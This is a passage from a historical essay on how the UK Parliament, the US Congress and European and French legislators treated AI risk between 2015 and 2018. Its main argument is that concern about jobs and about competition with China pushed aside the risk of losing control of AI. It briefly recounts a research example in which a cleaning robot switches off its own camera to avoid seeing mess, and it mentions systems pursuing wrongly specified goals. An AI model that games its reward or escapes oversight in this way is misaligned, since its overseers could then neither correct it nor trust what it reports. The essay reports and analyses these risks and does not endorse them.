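The House of Lords had appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence a few weeks earlier, with Clement-Jones as its chair, so he was leading both a formal inquiry and a company-funded group on the same subject. The committee received 223 written submissions, more than three times as many as the Commons inquiry, and heard 57 witnesses, nearly five times as many. Members visited three industry organisations (DeepMind, Microsoft Research and techUK, the trade association for technology companies) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge research centre that Price directed.

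Researchers on catastrophic risk wrote to the Lords as they had to the Commons. Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, drew on colleagues at both Cambridge centres. Its first section, on the benefits of AI, argued that the committee should care about how people share those benefits as well as how large they are. This opening may have made a wary committee more willing to read on. It also meant that even a centre for the study of existential risk began its evidence with the distribution of economic gains. The Leverhulme Centre sent a separate submission, written mainly by its executive director, Stephen Cave.

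The committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. In paragraph 16, it said it would use "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI because there had been "little to no progress" toward general AI, and it cited one professor's submission.

One submission was thin support for setting aside a whole branch of the question, although the committee had to limit its subject somehow and many researchers in 2018 would have agreed with the professor. The surveys Cotton-Barratt had described to the Commons two years earlier were easy to find, and they gave general AI even odds of arriving by the middle of the century. Little progress so far is also weak evidence about the next thirty years when researchers do not know which discoveries are still missing, a difficulty Price had raised in his evidence to the Commons. The definition did not remove the control risk in narrow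 systems either, since Jennings had told Dowd that nobody knew how to verify the learning systems of 2016.

This definition made the committee's conclusion about risk almost inevitable. It wrote that many hopes and fears about AI, including a world without work and superintelligent machines, were out of line with reality, and that the real opportunities and risks were more "mundane", though still pressing. The committee was as doubtful about mass unemployment as about loss of control, so if company witnesses had been trying to get peers to worry about jobs instead of runaway machines, they had only half succeeded.

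The report still addressed control of AI, but mainly as a matter of ethics. The committee proposed a code of five principles, the last of which was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Moyes had asked for this kind of rule in the Commons. It restricts what people may let AI do, but offers no protection against a system that deceives its makers when they never chose to give it that power.

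Some outsiders thought the peers were too confident. The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank that promotes new businesses, combined survey answers in its blog post *Artificial Intelligence?* to suggest that 14% of experts believed a hostile superintelligent AI might arrive soon. It also noted that Lord Kelvin, the first British scientist to join the House of Lords, had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew. It argued that the committee should keep an open mind, and suggested starting by talking to Lord Rees.

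The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, on a motion to take note of it, and agreed the motion without a vote.

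## The United States Congress, 2016 to 2018

Seven weeks after the Commons committee published its report, Senator Ted Cruz held what his office called the first congressional hearing solely on AI. Over the next two years, several congressional committees questioned executives, professors, officials and think-tank staff about it. Members raised the possibility of losing control of AI as readily as British MPs had, usually by quoting Elon Musk. They spent most of their time on work and education, and increasingly discussed China.

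### Cruz's five witnesses

Cruz was already somewhat familiar with the subject. He sat on the Joint Economic Committee, which had held the 1955 automation hearings under an earlier name. The committee had also held a hearing six months before Cruz's, recorded in *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016).

In its notice of the November hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee cited as background a White House report from October 2016. The report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the best way to prepare for such dangers was to work on smaller ones that already existed. So before any company witness spoke, the executive branch had given senators a reason to put off addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

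Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and co-chaired the Partnership on AI, a new association of technology companies, but told the senators that he was speaking for Microsoft. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote most about medicine and road safety, then listed problems, starting with jobs. On safety, he wrote that learning systems might take harmful actions nobody intended, and that some people feared systems that could modify themselves. He described possible remedies, including mathematical proofs that a system will stay within limits, monitoring while it runs, and fail-safe designs borrowed from other kinds of engineering. He added that as systems gain autonomy, their values need to match people's.

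Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google vice president, was most worried about a shortage of experts. His *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (Moore, 2016) estimated that one graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profits. Moore, who returned to Google two years later, suggested multi-year grants to keep the top 100 researchers in universities. He also wrote that the usual ways of verifying software did not fully work for systems that keep learning, as Nick Jennings had admitted to MPs that May.

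Greg Brockman was a co-founder of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory chaired by Sam Altman and Musk. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked for money for open research, public contests to measure progress, and cooperation between industry and government on safety. He pointed out that engineers had built the internet first and thought about security later, and that companies were still dealing with the consequences. He also wrote that AI was moving from narrow systems to general ones, the opposite of what the Lords committee would conclude in 2018. But his only recommendation on safety was for officials to meet companies to follow the technology's progress.

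The other two witnesses discussed their own fields. *Testimony of Dr. Andy Futreal* (2016) described how the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas was training IBM's Watson system to recommend lung cancer treatments. University auditors later reported that the hospital had spent about $62 million on Watson without putting it into clinical use. Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told senators that exploring the solar system needed AI but offered companies no clear financial motive, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016).

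A rough word count of four written statements shows how much room each subject got.

| Witness | Growth | Jobs, skills and training | China and other rivals | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz | 40 | 580 | None | 420, plus 100 on values |
| Moore | 30 | 900 | A mention of Beijing | 50 |
| Brockman | 70 | 100 | 70 | 200, including security and ethics |
| Futreal | None | A sentence on training doctors | None | None |

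Horvitz and Brockman wrote more about safety than growth. Jobs and skills took up the most space, but much of that concerned a shortage of AI experts rather than job losses. The Computing Research Association reported that the advice senators heard most often was to spend more on basic research. Its members would receive much of that money, and Moore sat on its government affairs committee. As in Britain, scientists asking for public funds had a reason to emphasise what AI could do for the country.

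### The forecasts they cited

Accenture's growth forecast was about two months old at the time of the hearing. Sen. Ted Cruz said in his opening statement, which his office published, that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40%. Brockman ended his statement with the same claim about growth, and argued that the United States had to lead in AI because the most powerful economy would eventually be the one that used AI most. Moore also cited the forecast, but wrote that AI might add "as much as 2 points" to annual growth, which was closer to Accenture's prediction for the United States. He also mentioned economists who feared for middle-income jobs.

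A senator could have taken this for three separate opinions, from a colleague, a laboratory and a university, but all three came from one consultancy, Accenture. None of the three mentioned that Accenture sold AI services, or that it had assumed in its model that people displaced by AI would find other work.

For his other forecast, Cruz correctly credited Forrester, a market research firm, with predicting that investment in AI would rise by more than 300% between 2016 and 2017. Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* changed this to a rise that "scientists are predicting" for the next few years.

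Horvitz wrote that McKinsey had estimated that "advanced digital capabilities" could add $2.2 trillion to American output by 2025. He gave no reference, but the figure matches the McKinsey Global Institute's *Digital America* (2015), a report on digital technology in general. The report added up the possible gains from online job-matching, the analysis of large data sets, and sensors connected to the internet, and $2.2 trillion was the top of its range. AI could contribute to all of these, but McKinsey did not isolate its share. Horvitz's wording was accurate, but his previous sentence was about the wealth that AI would create, so a reader in a hurry would probably have credited AI with the whole amount.

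Horvitz and Brockman both also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others. It was the paper on practical safety problems that the Commons committee had mentioned in its report. The paper uses the example of a hypothetical cleaning robot that learns from rewards. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. If it earned rewards for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits that were safe in an office into a factory where they were dangerous. Its owners also could not check everything it did. All these problems can occur in a narrow system that is neither conscious nor hostile.

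Horvitz cited the paper in a footnote and Brockman called it a roadmap for research, but neither written statement described its example of a robot that blinds itself to avoid finding dirt. That example would have been a much better introduction to control risk than the one discussed at the hearing.

### When Skynet goes online

Cruz asked the panel, "Does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", according to Route Fifty (2016). Horvitz replied that nothing like the weapons system in The Terminator was possible with current technology. He added that working now on basic questions, such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming, would help as AI advanced.

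Cruz also asked whether Musk was right that developers were "summoning the demon". The Computing Research Association reported that the panel saw no imminent threat, and that Moore compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that could handle only very specific data. But all the witnesses agreed it was time to start thinking about the danger. According to The Register, Brockman said general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and preferred to work on questions that researchers could already answer.

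This answer was more balanced than the one MPs had received from their first panel. Horvitz was less worried than his testimony might suggest. In 2015 he had told the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI, as Gizmodo's *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation Into Artificial Intelligence* recalled the day before the hearing. Horvitz still told senators that the problem deserved research. The earliest date in Brockman's range was 2026, only ten years away, but none of these accounts of the hearing records a senator asking what the country should do before then.

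Senators had more to say about work. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, also quoted Musk, but chose his warning that robots might take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. The presidential election three weeks earlier had been partly about lost jobs, and Nelson wondered what to do for truck drivers who did not want to retrain to work on computers. Riley judged in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* that job creation dominated the hearing. Nelson drew his question from his voters' concerns and a television interview, and took little of it from the witnesses.

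### Musk's speech to the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. Governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong, he said, but with AI that would be too late. He called for an agency that would learn about the technology before writing rules for it. Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had attracted self-driving car companies to the state with light regulation, objected that it made no sense to regulate before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that this was why the agency should begin by learning.

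Musk had a stake in AI, since he co-chaired OpenAI and ran Tesla, whose cars relied on it, but he had also made a specific proposal that legislators could have debated. Congress mostly heard the alarming part. In June 2018 the chairwoman of a House subcommittee quoted the line about civilisation and did not mention the agency. The Daily Dot had printed Musk's remark about the demon, from a 2014 talk, with the sentences before it, in which he called for "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". Without the proposal, the quotation raised the question of whether Musk was exaggerating, which a panel of computer scientists could answer quickly.

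### The case against alarm

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued most persistently that he was. It receives money from foundations and technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Intel. In January 2016 it gave its annual "Luddite Award", a mock prize for opponents of progress, to people warning of an AI apocalypse. But in June 2015 it had also held a public debate on superintelligence whose speakers included Stuart Russell and Nate Soares, who both took the danger seriously.

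ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, testified in December 2017 at a Senate hearing on machine learning. In *Testimony of Daniel Castro* (2017), he wrote that people who feared that AI would abolish most jobs or wipe out humanity were confusing narrow AI with AGI. He added that AGI would exist only in Hollywood scripts for the foreseeable future.

Castro was just as dismissive of Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate. He objected that it included jobs machines were unlikely to take over, such as fashion modelling, and left out the new jobs that would appear when higher wages or lower prices led people to spend more. He also argued that it implied productivity growth only slightly faster than in the mid-1990s, when employment was rising. But he repeated growth forecasts from McKinsey, Deloitte and Accenture without criticism, even though Accenture had based its forecast partly on the scores behind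 the 47%.

The most important part of Castro's argument was what he called the innovation principle, which held that governments should deal with risks as they arise, or let markets do so, and should not hold back a technology because of speculative fears. This is sensible for many products. For instance, if a lender's software unfairly rejects good customers, a rival can profit by lending to them, regulators can act, and engineers can correct the program within days. But the principle depends on people still being able to correct the system after the first serious failure. Castro's only answer to the possibility that they couldn't was that such systems were far away.

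He told senators that debates about AI focused too much on lost jobs and biased algorithms and too little on "the much more pressing concern" of falling behind other countries, above all China. So the think tank with the clearest business backing was trying to shift Congress's attention away from job losses as well as from loss of control.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019) lists the hearing's witnesses as Castro, IBM vice president Dario Gil, the head of the software industry's trade association, and two professors. The chairman, Roger Wicker, included "human control and oversight" among the matters to address as the technology developed. Gil cited another Accenture study, of more than 1,000 companies, which predicted new jobs for people who would train AI systems and explain their decisions. Senator Brian Schatz said it was hard to believe that the federal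 government had no AI policy. He said the government should not buy systems whose decisions it could not explain, and he planned to propose an independent commission on AI.

### The caucus and the Oversight hearings

In May 2017, Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, started the Artificial Intelligence Caucus to inform colleagues about the technology's economic and social effects. A caucus, like a British all-party group, has no formal powers, but it gives outsiders a list of interested members to approach.

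A House Oversight subcommittee carried out the most thorough inquiry of the period, holding three hearings between February and April 2018. It was led by Will Hurd, a Texas Republican and former intelligence officer, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat. Witnesses at the first hearing included representatives of the chip makers Intel and Nvidia, as well as Oren Etzioni, head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and a well-known critic of Bostrom. In 2016 Etzioni had asked leading AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and more than 90% of the 80 who replied said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. Federal officials spoke at the second hearing. At the third, members heard from Jack Clark of OpenAI, the director of the Partnership on AI, a consumer electronics association, and Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard.

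In September 2018 Hurd and Kelly published their conclusions in *Rise of the Machines*. The title comes from a *Terminator* film, but their four main concerns were the workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use. They recommended more money for research, better training, and reviews of existing rules to see whether they covered AI.

Researchers who also worked on control risk had helped put malicious use on the agenda. In February 2018 Clark and 25 others, several of them from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that had written to the British Parliament, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It described how criminals and hostile states could use AI for hacking, propaganda and drone attacks. Representative Bill Foster told colleagues that he had stayed up "way too late" reading it. The institutes found it easier to interest Congress in the misuse of AI, for which agencies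 and committees already existed, than in systems that acted against their makers' instructions.

### The rise of China

Cruz had warned in 2016 that "China, Russia and other foreign governments" might take the lead in AI. He based this on a *Wall Street Journal* article about ambitions in China's internet industry. Such warnings gained a firmer basis in July 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and American politicians quoted the line for years.

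Security institutes turned these events into policy advice. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes money from arms manufacturers such as Northrop Grumman and Boeing, from governments and from foundations. In its report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania used Chinese military writings to argue that China's armed forces saw AI as a chance to overtake the United States. In March 2018 the centre set up a task force on AI and national security, co-chaired by Moore. At Harvard, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017) for an American intelligence research agency. They compared AI's possible military effects to those of nuclear weapons and aircraft.

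These researchers also considered the problem of control. Kania's title refers to a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow, which is close to Wiener's worry. One of the three goals Allen and Chan named for American policy was to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Paul Scharre, also at the Center for a New American Security, had warned in 2016 that a faulty autonomous weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition or someone regained control. But Congress found it easier to act on the goal of staying ahead, which called for money and a strategy, than on avoiding catastrophe, which might call for restraint.

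Some of the evidence of a Chinese lead was weak. In June 2018 Lamar Smith, chairman of the House science committee, told members that by some accounts China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030, while the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI was "only" $600 million in 2016. But the Chinese total covered about twelve years. Spread evenly, it comes to less than $600 million a year, roughly the same as the Pentagon's spending. Actual Chinese spending may have been much higher, since nobody outside China had reliable figures, but Smith's numbers did not show that the United States was behind.

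During the similar alarm over Japan in 1983, President Reagan's science adviser told members that no crash programme was needed. In June 2018, by contrast, three witnesses all said yes when Representative Randy Weber asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a really bad spot. Cruz was still using the theme years later, calling the consequences of losing the race to China "catastrophic" after a hearing with Altman (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

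### Two forecasts of AGI, 26 June 2018

Weber asked his question at a joint hearing of two House science subcommittees. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (House science committee, 2018), contains the clearest disagreement about AGI that Congress heard in these years.

In remarks made before any witness spoke, Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, began by explaining the difference between narrow AI and AGI. She said the country was "decades away" from AGI. She then quoted Musk and asked whether AGI might develop to a point where "we will lose control over machines of our own creation". She said this sounded far-fetched but that scientists were discussing it. In the short term, however, she said her constituents were worried about "less existential issues" such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. She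 also mentioned sponsoring the AI JOBS Act, a bill to prepare workers for AI.

Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, testified first. His office had published an assessment of AI that spring, based on a meeting of experts the previous year. He said that AGI was unlikely "for decades if at all", which was what most of those experts believed. Persons had no commercial interest in AI, and his agency had inherited part of the Office of Technology Assessment's work, but his testimony was as reassuring as any company's.

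Brockman disagreed. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said it might arrive sooner than people expected. His main evidence was an OpenAI study, which found that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. He reported a 300,000-fold increase, whereas the usual pace of improvement in computer chips would have produced a twelvefold increase over the same period. He expected the trend to continue for another five years, and claimed only that nobody could "confidently rule it out" as enough to produce AGI.

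He then named three ways AGI could do harm. Machines might pursue goals their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people might take over systems already in use, or the economy might grow out of control without improving people's lives. Above all, he asked the government to measure progress so that it could plan from forecasts instead of intuition.

Brockman mentioned in passing that one of OpenAI's recent systems had learned by reading 7,000 books, and no member asked about it. OpenAI had released this system, the first GPT, two weeks earlier, and its successors include the models behind ChatGPT. Brockman's warning has held up much better than the assessment Persons presented.

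### What the members asked

Twelve members asked questions, and several covered more than one subject.

| Subject | Members who asked about it |
|---|---|
| Jobs, skills or education | Comstock, Lipinski, Weber, Rohrabacher, Bonamici, McNerney, Palmer, Tonko, Foster |
| Hacking, crime or weapons | Veasey, Lesko, McNerney, Palmer |
| Ethics or diversity | Bonamici, Esty |
| Competition with other countries | Weber, Lesko |
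| When AGI might arrive | Lipinski |
| Worst-case outcomes | Veasey |
| Goals that people specify wrongly | None |

Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, noticed the conflict between the witnesses and asked them to explain it. Brockman repeated his argument about computing power. Persons replied that many researchers were "mildly skeptical", since nobody had properly defined human intelligence, let alone copied it. Neither answered the other's main point. Lipinski was short of time, so he cut Persons off and asked about jobs.

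Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked whether "doomsday-like" scenarios were a legitimate concern. Brockman said that badly built technology, malicious actors and disputes over whose values a system would follow were all real risks. Persons warned against letting science fiction guide the discussion. Veasey followed up on malicious actors. Later, Brockman told Gary Palmer of Alabama that systems acting against their operators' values could cause disruption on a very large scale. Palmer then asked about military uses of space.

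Brockman raised the risk of losing control of AI three times, and each time the discussion moved to something else. He may have made it easier for members to change the subject by always presenting this risk alongside hacking, which they already understood. He also told them that no new agency was needed and that nobody could do much to change how soon the technology would arrive. Like Owen Cotton-Barratt in London, he described a serious danger but gave legislators little to do about it.

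The third witness, Fei-Fei Li, changed the subject more directly. She taught at Stanford and was chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, but she appeared for AI4ALL, a charity that introduces under-represented students to AI. Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut said general AI was really the issue for her, then asked about ethics and diversity. Li recalled the earlier talk of doomsday and said that a lack of diversity among AI's leaders in twenty years "would be my doomsday scenario". She had good reasons to worry, including face recognition that worked best on white men. But a member who wanted an answer about loss of control would have heard about a different problem.

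Foster took Brockman's main argument most seriously. He was a physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s and had recently worked through part of a tutorial on Google's AI software. He said that the algorithms had changed little since the 1990s but the computing power was "breathtaking", and that this alone would bring a huge leap forward. He also complained that the Government Accountability Office's experts had given their opinions a year earlier, and called for the return of the Office of Technology Assessment. When he asked whether Congress had enough technical expertise, Weber offered to answer for the witnesses.

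Veasey had opened by saying that, according to a study by Gartner, a technology research firm, AI would generate 2.3 million jobs by 2020. He added, "that's a lot of jobs". When Gartner published that figure in December 2017, it also predicted that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs. The net gain was 500,000, less than a quarter of the number Veasey gave. Gartner's own headline was that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, but Veasey did not mention the losses, and neither did anyone else at the hearing.

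### The bills

Delaney and Senator Maria Cantwell introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act on the day Castro testified. It would have created an advisory committee at the Commerce Department to study competitiveness, jobs, bias and privacy. The bill defined AGI, but the committee's listed tasks did not include studying how to control such a system. The AI JOBS Act, which Comstock supported, would have required the Labor Department to report on AI and the workforce. Congress passed neither bill.

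A third proposal succeeded. In March 2018, Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee, introduced a bill to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress added the commission to the annual defence bill, which President Trump signed that August. The commission's main task was to advise on how the United States could keep its technological advantage, though the law also required it to consider the risk that military AI could escalate a conflict.

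Members had talked far more about jobs than about defence, so the amount of discussion does not explain which bill passed. Stefanik's proposal had a procedural advantage, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and can attach smaller measures to it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission. Three other members, Horvitz, Moore and Chien, had been Cruz's witnesses in 2016.

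## The European, French and German parliaments, 2015 to 2020

In January 2015, more than a year before the Commons inquiry began, the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament set up a working group on robots and AI. Its chair, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, included a warning about losing control of AI in a draft resolution, but other members cut most of the warning. To learn about AI, the French parliament relied on its permanent science office, and the German Bundestag gave outside experts seats on a commission. Neither gave the risk of losing control as much weight as Delvaux's first draft did.

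### Delvaux's advisers

The European Parliament can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law but cannot propose one itself. Because the Legal Affairs Committee deals with civil law, the working group concentrated on who should pay when a robot causes harm. The group included members from the committees on industry, consumer protection and employment. The draft's explanatory statement includes thanks to experts "from very diverse backgrounds" but does not name them.

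Some of the groundwork came from RoboLaw, an EU-funded project of lawyers and engineers led from the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, which had published guidelines on regulating robots in 2014. The Legal Affairs Committee also asked for a study from the Parliament's technology assessment body, Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), which has a panel of MEPs and a small permanent staff.

*How will robots change our lives* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes a STOA study that looked ahead to 2050 in three phases. Researchers first listed technical trends in areas such as farming, health care and transport. Engineers and social scientists then wrote scenarios of what might go wrong. In the last phase, called "legal backcasting", the team worked backwards from each concern to the laws that might need changing. The study's overall conclusions were about accountability, liability,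 data ownership, privacy and the safety of people working near robots. STOA published the study in June 2016, just after Delvaux's draft, and offered its legal findings to eight committees. This method is useful to a legislature, but it favours dangers that an existing law or committee already covers, and none covered loss of control.

Some researchers stood to gain from the resolution. The European Parliament committee's final version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), called for more support for SPARC, a partnership between the Commission and robotics companies and researchers. It also called for consultation on liability policy with a "European-wide research and development project dedicated to robotics and neuroscience". It did not name the project, but the description fits the Human Brain Project, which the EU was already funding.

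### How members cut the warning about control

Delvaux's draft of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* is dated 31 May 2016, a week after Owen Cotton-Barratt gave British MPs the results of surveys on human-level AI. In a recital, an opening clause that gives a reason for the resolution, Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability to ensure "the survival of the species".

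Members proposed amendments to this recital that October. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the statement that AI could surpass people but cut everything about control. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, wanted to keep the warning and add that AI needed close monitoring. Delvaux herself proposed changing only the timing, from "within the space of a few decades" to "in a long-term perspective".

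None of these amendments came with a written reason. Schaake and van Miltenburg also proposed that developers should build in security and ethics from the start and accept legal liability for the quality of their products, so they were not simply trying to protect developers. The Parliament adopted the wording of this proposal almost unchanged.

The committee settled on a version close to Voss's, but with Delvaux's longer timescale. The warning had already been removed by the time the full Parliament voted. The table compares the three versions, ending with the resolution Parliament adopted, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

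| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass human intellect | Within a few decades | In the long term | In the long term |
| What might follow | Loss of control, perhaps a threat to human survival | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Human control | Mentioned as something people might lose | Essential "at all times" | Essential "at all times" |
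| Basic income | Member states should seriously consider it | Part of a debate on tax and welfare | Removed |
| Paying for lost jobs | Companies might have to report how much they gain from robots | Consider a tax or fee on robots | Removed |
| Legal status for robots | An option to study | An option to study, "in the long run" | An option to study, "in the long run" |

The final text is stronger on control in one respect. The committee added a numbered paragraph, where a resolution states what the Parliament wants, saying it was essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". It also called for research into long-term risks. But the paragraph on control does not explain why control might fail or how anyone could guarantee it. It begins with robots that complement workers and ends with people who become emotionally attached to robots. Someone who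 read only the final text could easily assume that engineers already knew how to keep intelligent machines under control, although scientists had told MPs in London that they did not know how to verify systems that keep learning.

Members also cut Delvaux's most hopeful claim, that robotics and AI might eventually bring "virtually unbounded prosperity". They amended four recitals to add that rules should not stifle or hinder innovation. The committee was now less willing to speculate about the distant future and worried more about discouraging industry.

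### What the vote removed

On 16 February 2017, the Parliament passed the resolution by more than three votes to one, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. In the same session, members removed the committee's strongest language about jobs, including a recital warning that robots might take over much human work "without fully replenishing the lost jobs" and suggesting a tax on robots to pay for retraining. They also cut the call for a debate on welfare and a basic income, and a proposal to help consumers sue manufacturers together.

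The day before the vote, Felix Reda, a German Pirate Party member of the Parliament, used *Ensuring people’s self-determination in the age of robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017) to draw attention to the passage on new employment models and the future of tax and welfare. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) quoted Delvaux as disappointed that a "right-wing coalition" of liberals, Christian Democrats and conservatives had refused to consider possible harm to the job market. Schaake and van Miltenburg, both liberals, had themselves proposed a European debate on basic income four months earlier.

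The Parliament weakened the warnings about both jobs and control, so this case does not fit well with the claim that concern about jobs displaced concern about control. The resolution still discusses employment at length, but mostly in terms of skills, new kinds of work and a shortage of computer specialists. One new recital began with the observation that technology had raised employment for 200 years. On the day of the vote, the Christian Democrats used the EPP Group's *AI* (2017) to present the resolution as a way to boost innovation, settle liability and set ethical standards. They also called the European Parliament the first parliament to debate robotics and AI, which overlooked both Westminster and Washington.

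Delano (2017) reported that sources in Brussels had called Delvaux's draft far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem eager to create a robotics agency or write a liability law. The research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, praised the report in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* and pointed to SPARC, an investment programme that he said was already looking into ethics and law as well as research. The Commission was thus answering a request for new rules partly with a programme that already existed.

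### Electronic persons

The resolution's most controversial idea was that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. It was one of six options Delvaux wanted the Commission to study. Others included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register showing who had paid into the fund for each robot.

Another option in the draft would let a manufacturer that contributed to a robot's fund limit its liability for damage to property. If a warehouse robot with a €100,000 fund caused a fire that destroyed €150,000 worth of goods, the owner could recover only €100,000. Electronic personality would make the robot itself legally responsible, which could make it even harder to hold the people who built it liable.

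The Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. She argued that making a robot a legal person would be an elaborate fiction with no purpose if a human being was behind the robot. If nobody was, the law would be treating a machine with no will of its own as a legal actor. She asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, and concluded that insurance and a fund would compensate victims better.

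Nevejans nevertheless agreed with Delvaux about control. She wrote that humanity's ability to control its creations was "worth reiterating", and wanted the proposed European agency to identify potentially dangerous research and regulate it strictly. Her evidence was thin, consisting mainly of a newspaper article about warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. She also worried about machines becoming conscious, which is a separate problem.

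She finished the study in October 2016, the same month members proposed cutting the warning she had endorsed. The committee removed the warning despite having advice from an academic it had chosen, and kept the idea of electronic persons, which she had told it to drop.

In April 2018, more than 150 European experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, made a similar case against electronic persons in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and might let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The Commission did not take up the idea. Delvaux had meant it to solve a practical problem about compensation, but it made the whole report easier to dismiss as science fiction.

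According to L24's *Seminar on robotics*, people mostly asked Delvaux about privacy, unemployment, robots' legal rights and misuse during a live Facebook session before the vote. A formal public consultation opened in February 2017 and closed in June, after the resolution had passed. It drew about 300 responses, and most respondents liked robotics and AI but wanted public regulation, preferably at European or international level.

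Even a good liability law would have dealt with only part of control risk. A manufacturer that may have to pay damages has a reason to test its robots carefully, but that incentive weakens if the damage could far exceed its assets and insurance. Compensation is also useless after a disaster that leaves nobody able to claim it. Delvaux's recital about the survival of the species was therefore an odd introduction to a proposal on civil liability, though the working group's remit left it little choice of remedy.

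### France and "demystified" AI

The French parliament has had a science office since 1983. The Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, with a small staff and a council of scientists. It appoints members of parliament to investigate a subject and sign the report, whereas staff and contractors wrote the studies at the American Office of Technology Assessment.

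In 2016 the Senate's economic affairs committee asked the office to study AI. The office gave the job to Claude de Ganay, a conservative deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a socialist senator. They interviewed researchers, lawyers, philosophers and company representatives, and held a public hearing in January 2017. They heard from specialists including the computer scientists Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Laurence Devillers and the roboticist Raja Chatila, all of whom also worked on ethics. Ganascia was about to publish a book in which he called it a myth that machines will start improving themselves beyond human control, an idea known as the singularity.

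De Ganay and Gillot published their report in March 2017, a month after the European resolution. Its title called for AI that was "controlled, useful and demystified". "Controlled" meant as safe, transparent and fair as possible, and "useful" meant that it should benefit everyone. They wanted AI "demystified" because they thought public resistance came largely from unfounded visions of catastrophe. They regarded a future confrontation between people and machines as dystopian science fiction, and expected AI to add to human intelligence instead of competing with it.

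Their fifteen proposals included a charter for AI and robotics, a national institute to lead public debate on ethics, help for workers whose jobs would change, and more basic research. They also warned against overly heavy legal constraints on researchers and against spectacular or alarmist uses of the term "artificial intelligence".

This is stronger evidence that informants steered legislators away from the issue of loss of control than anything in Delvaux's papers, although de Ganay and Gillot were legislators themselves, working for a public office with no commercial interest. Many of the scientists they relied on had good reason to be tired of questions about killer robots. But de Ganay and Gillot went further than calling the danger distant and treated fear of it as an obstacle to public acceptance. A reader could conclude that the right response was better public education, even though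 researchers were already working on technical problems such as how to interrupt a learning system safely.

### The Bundestag's study commission

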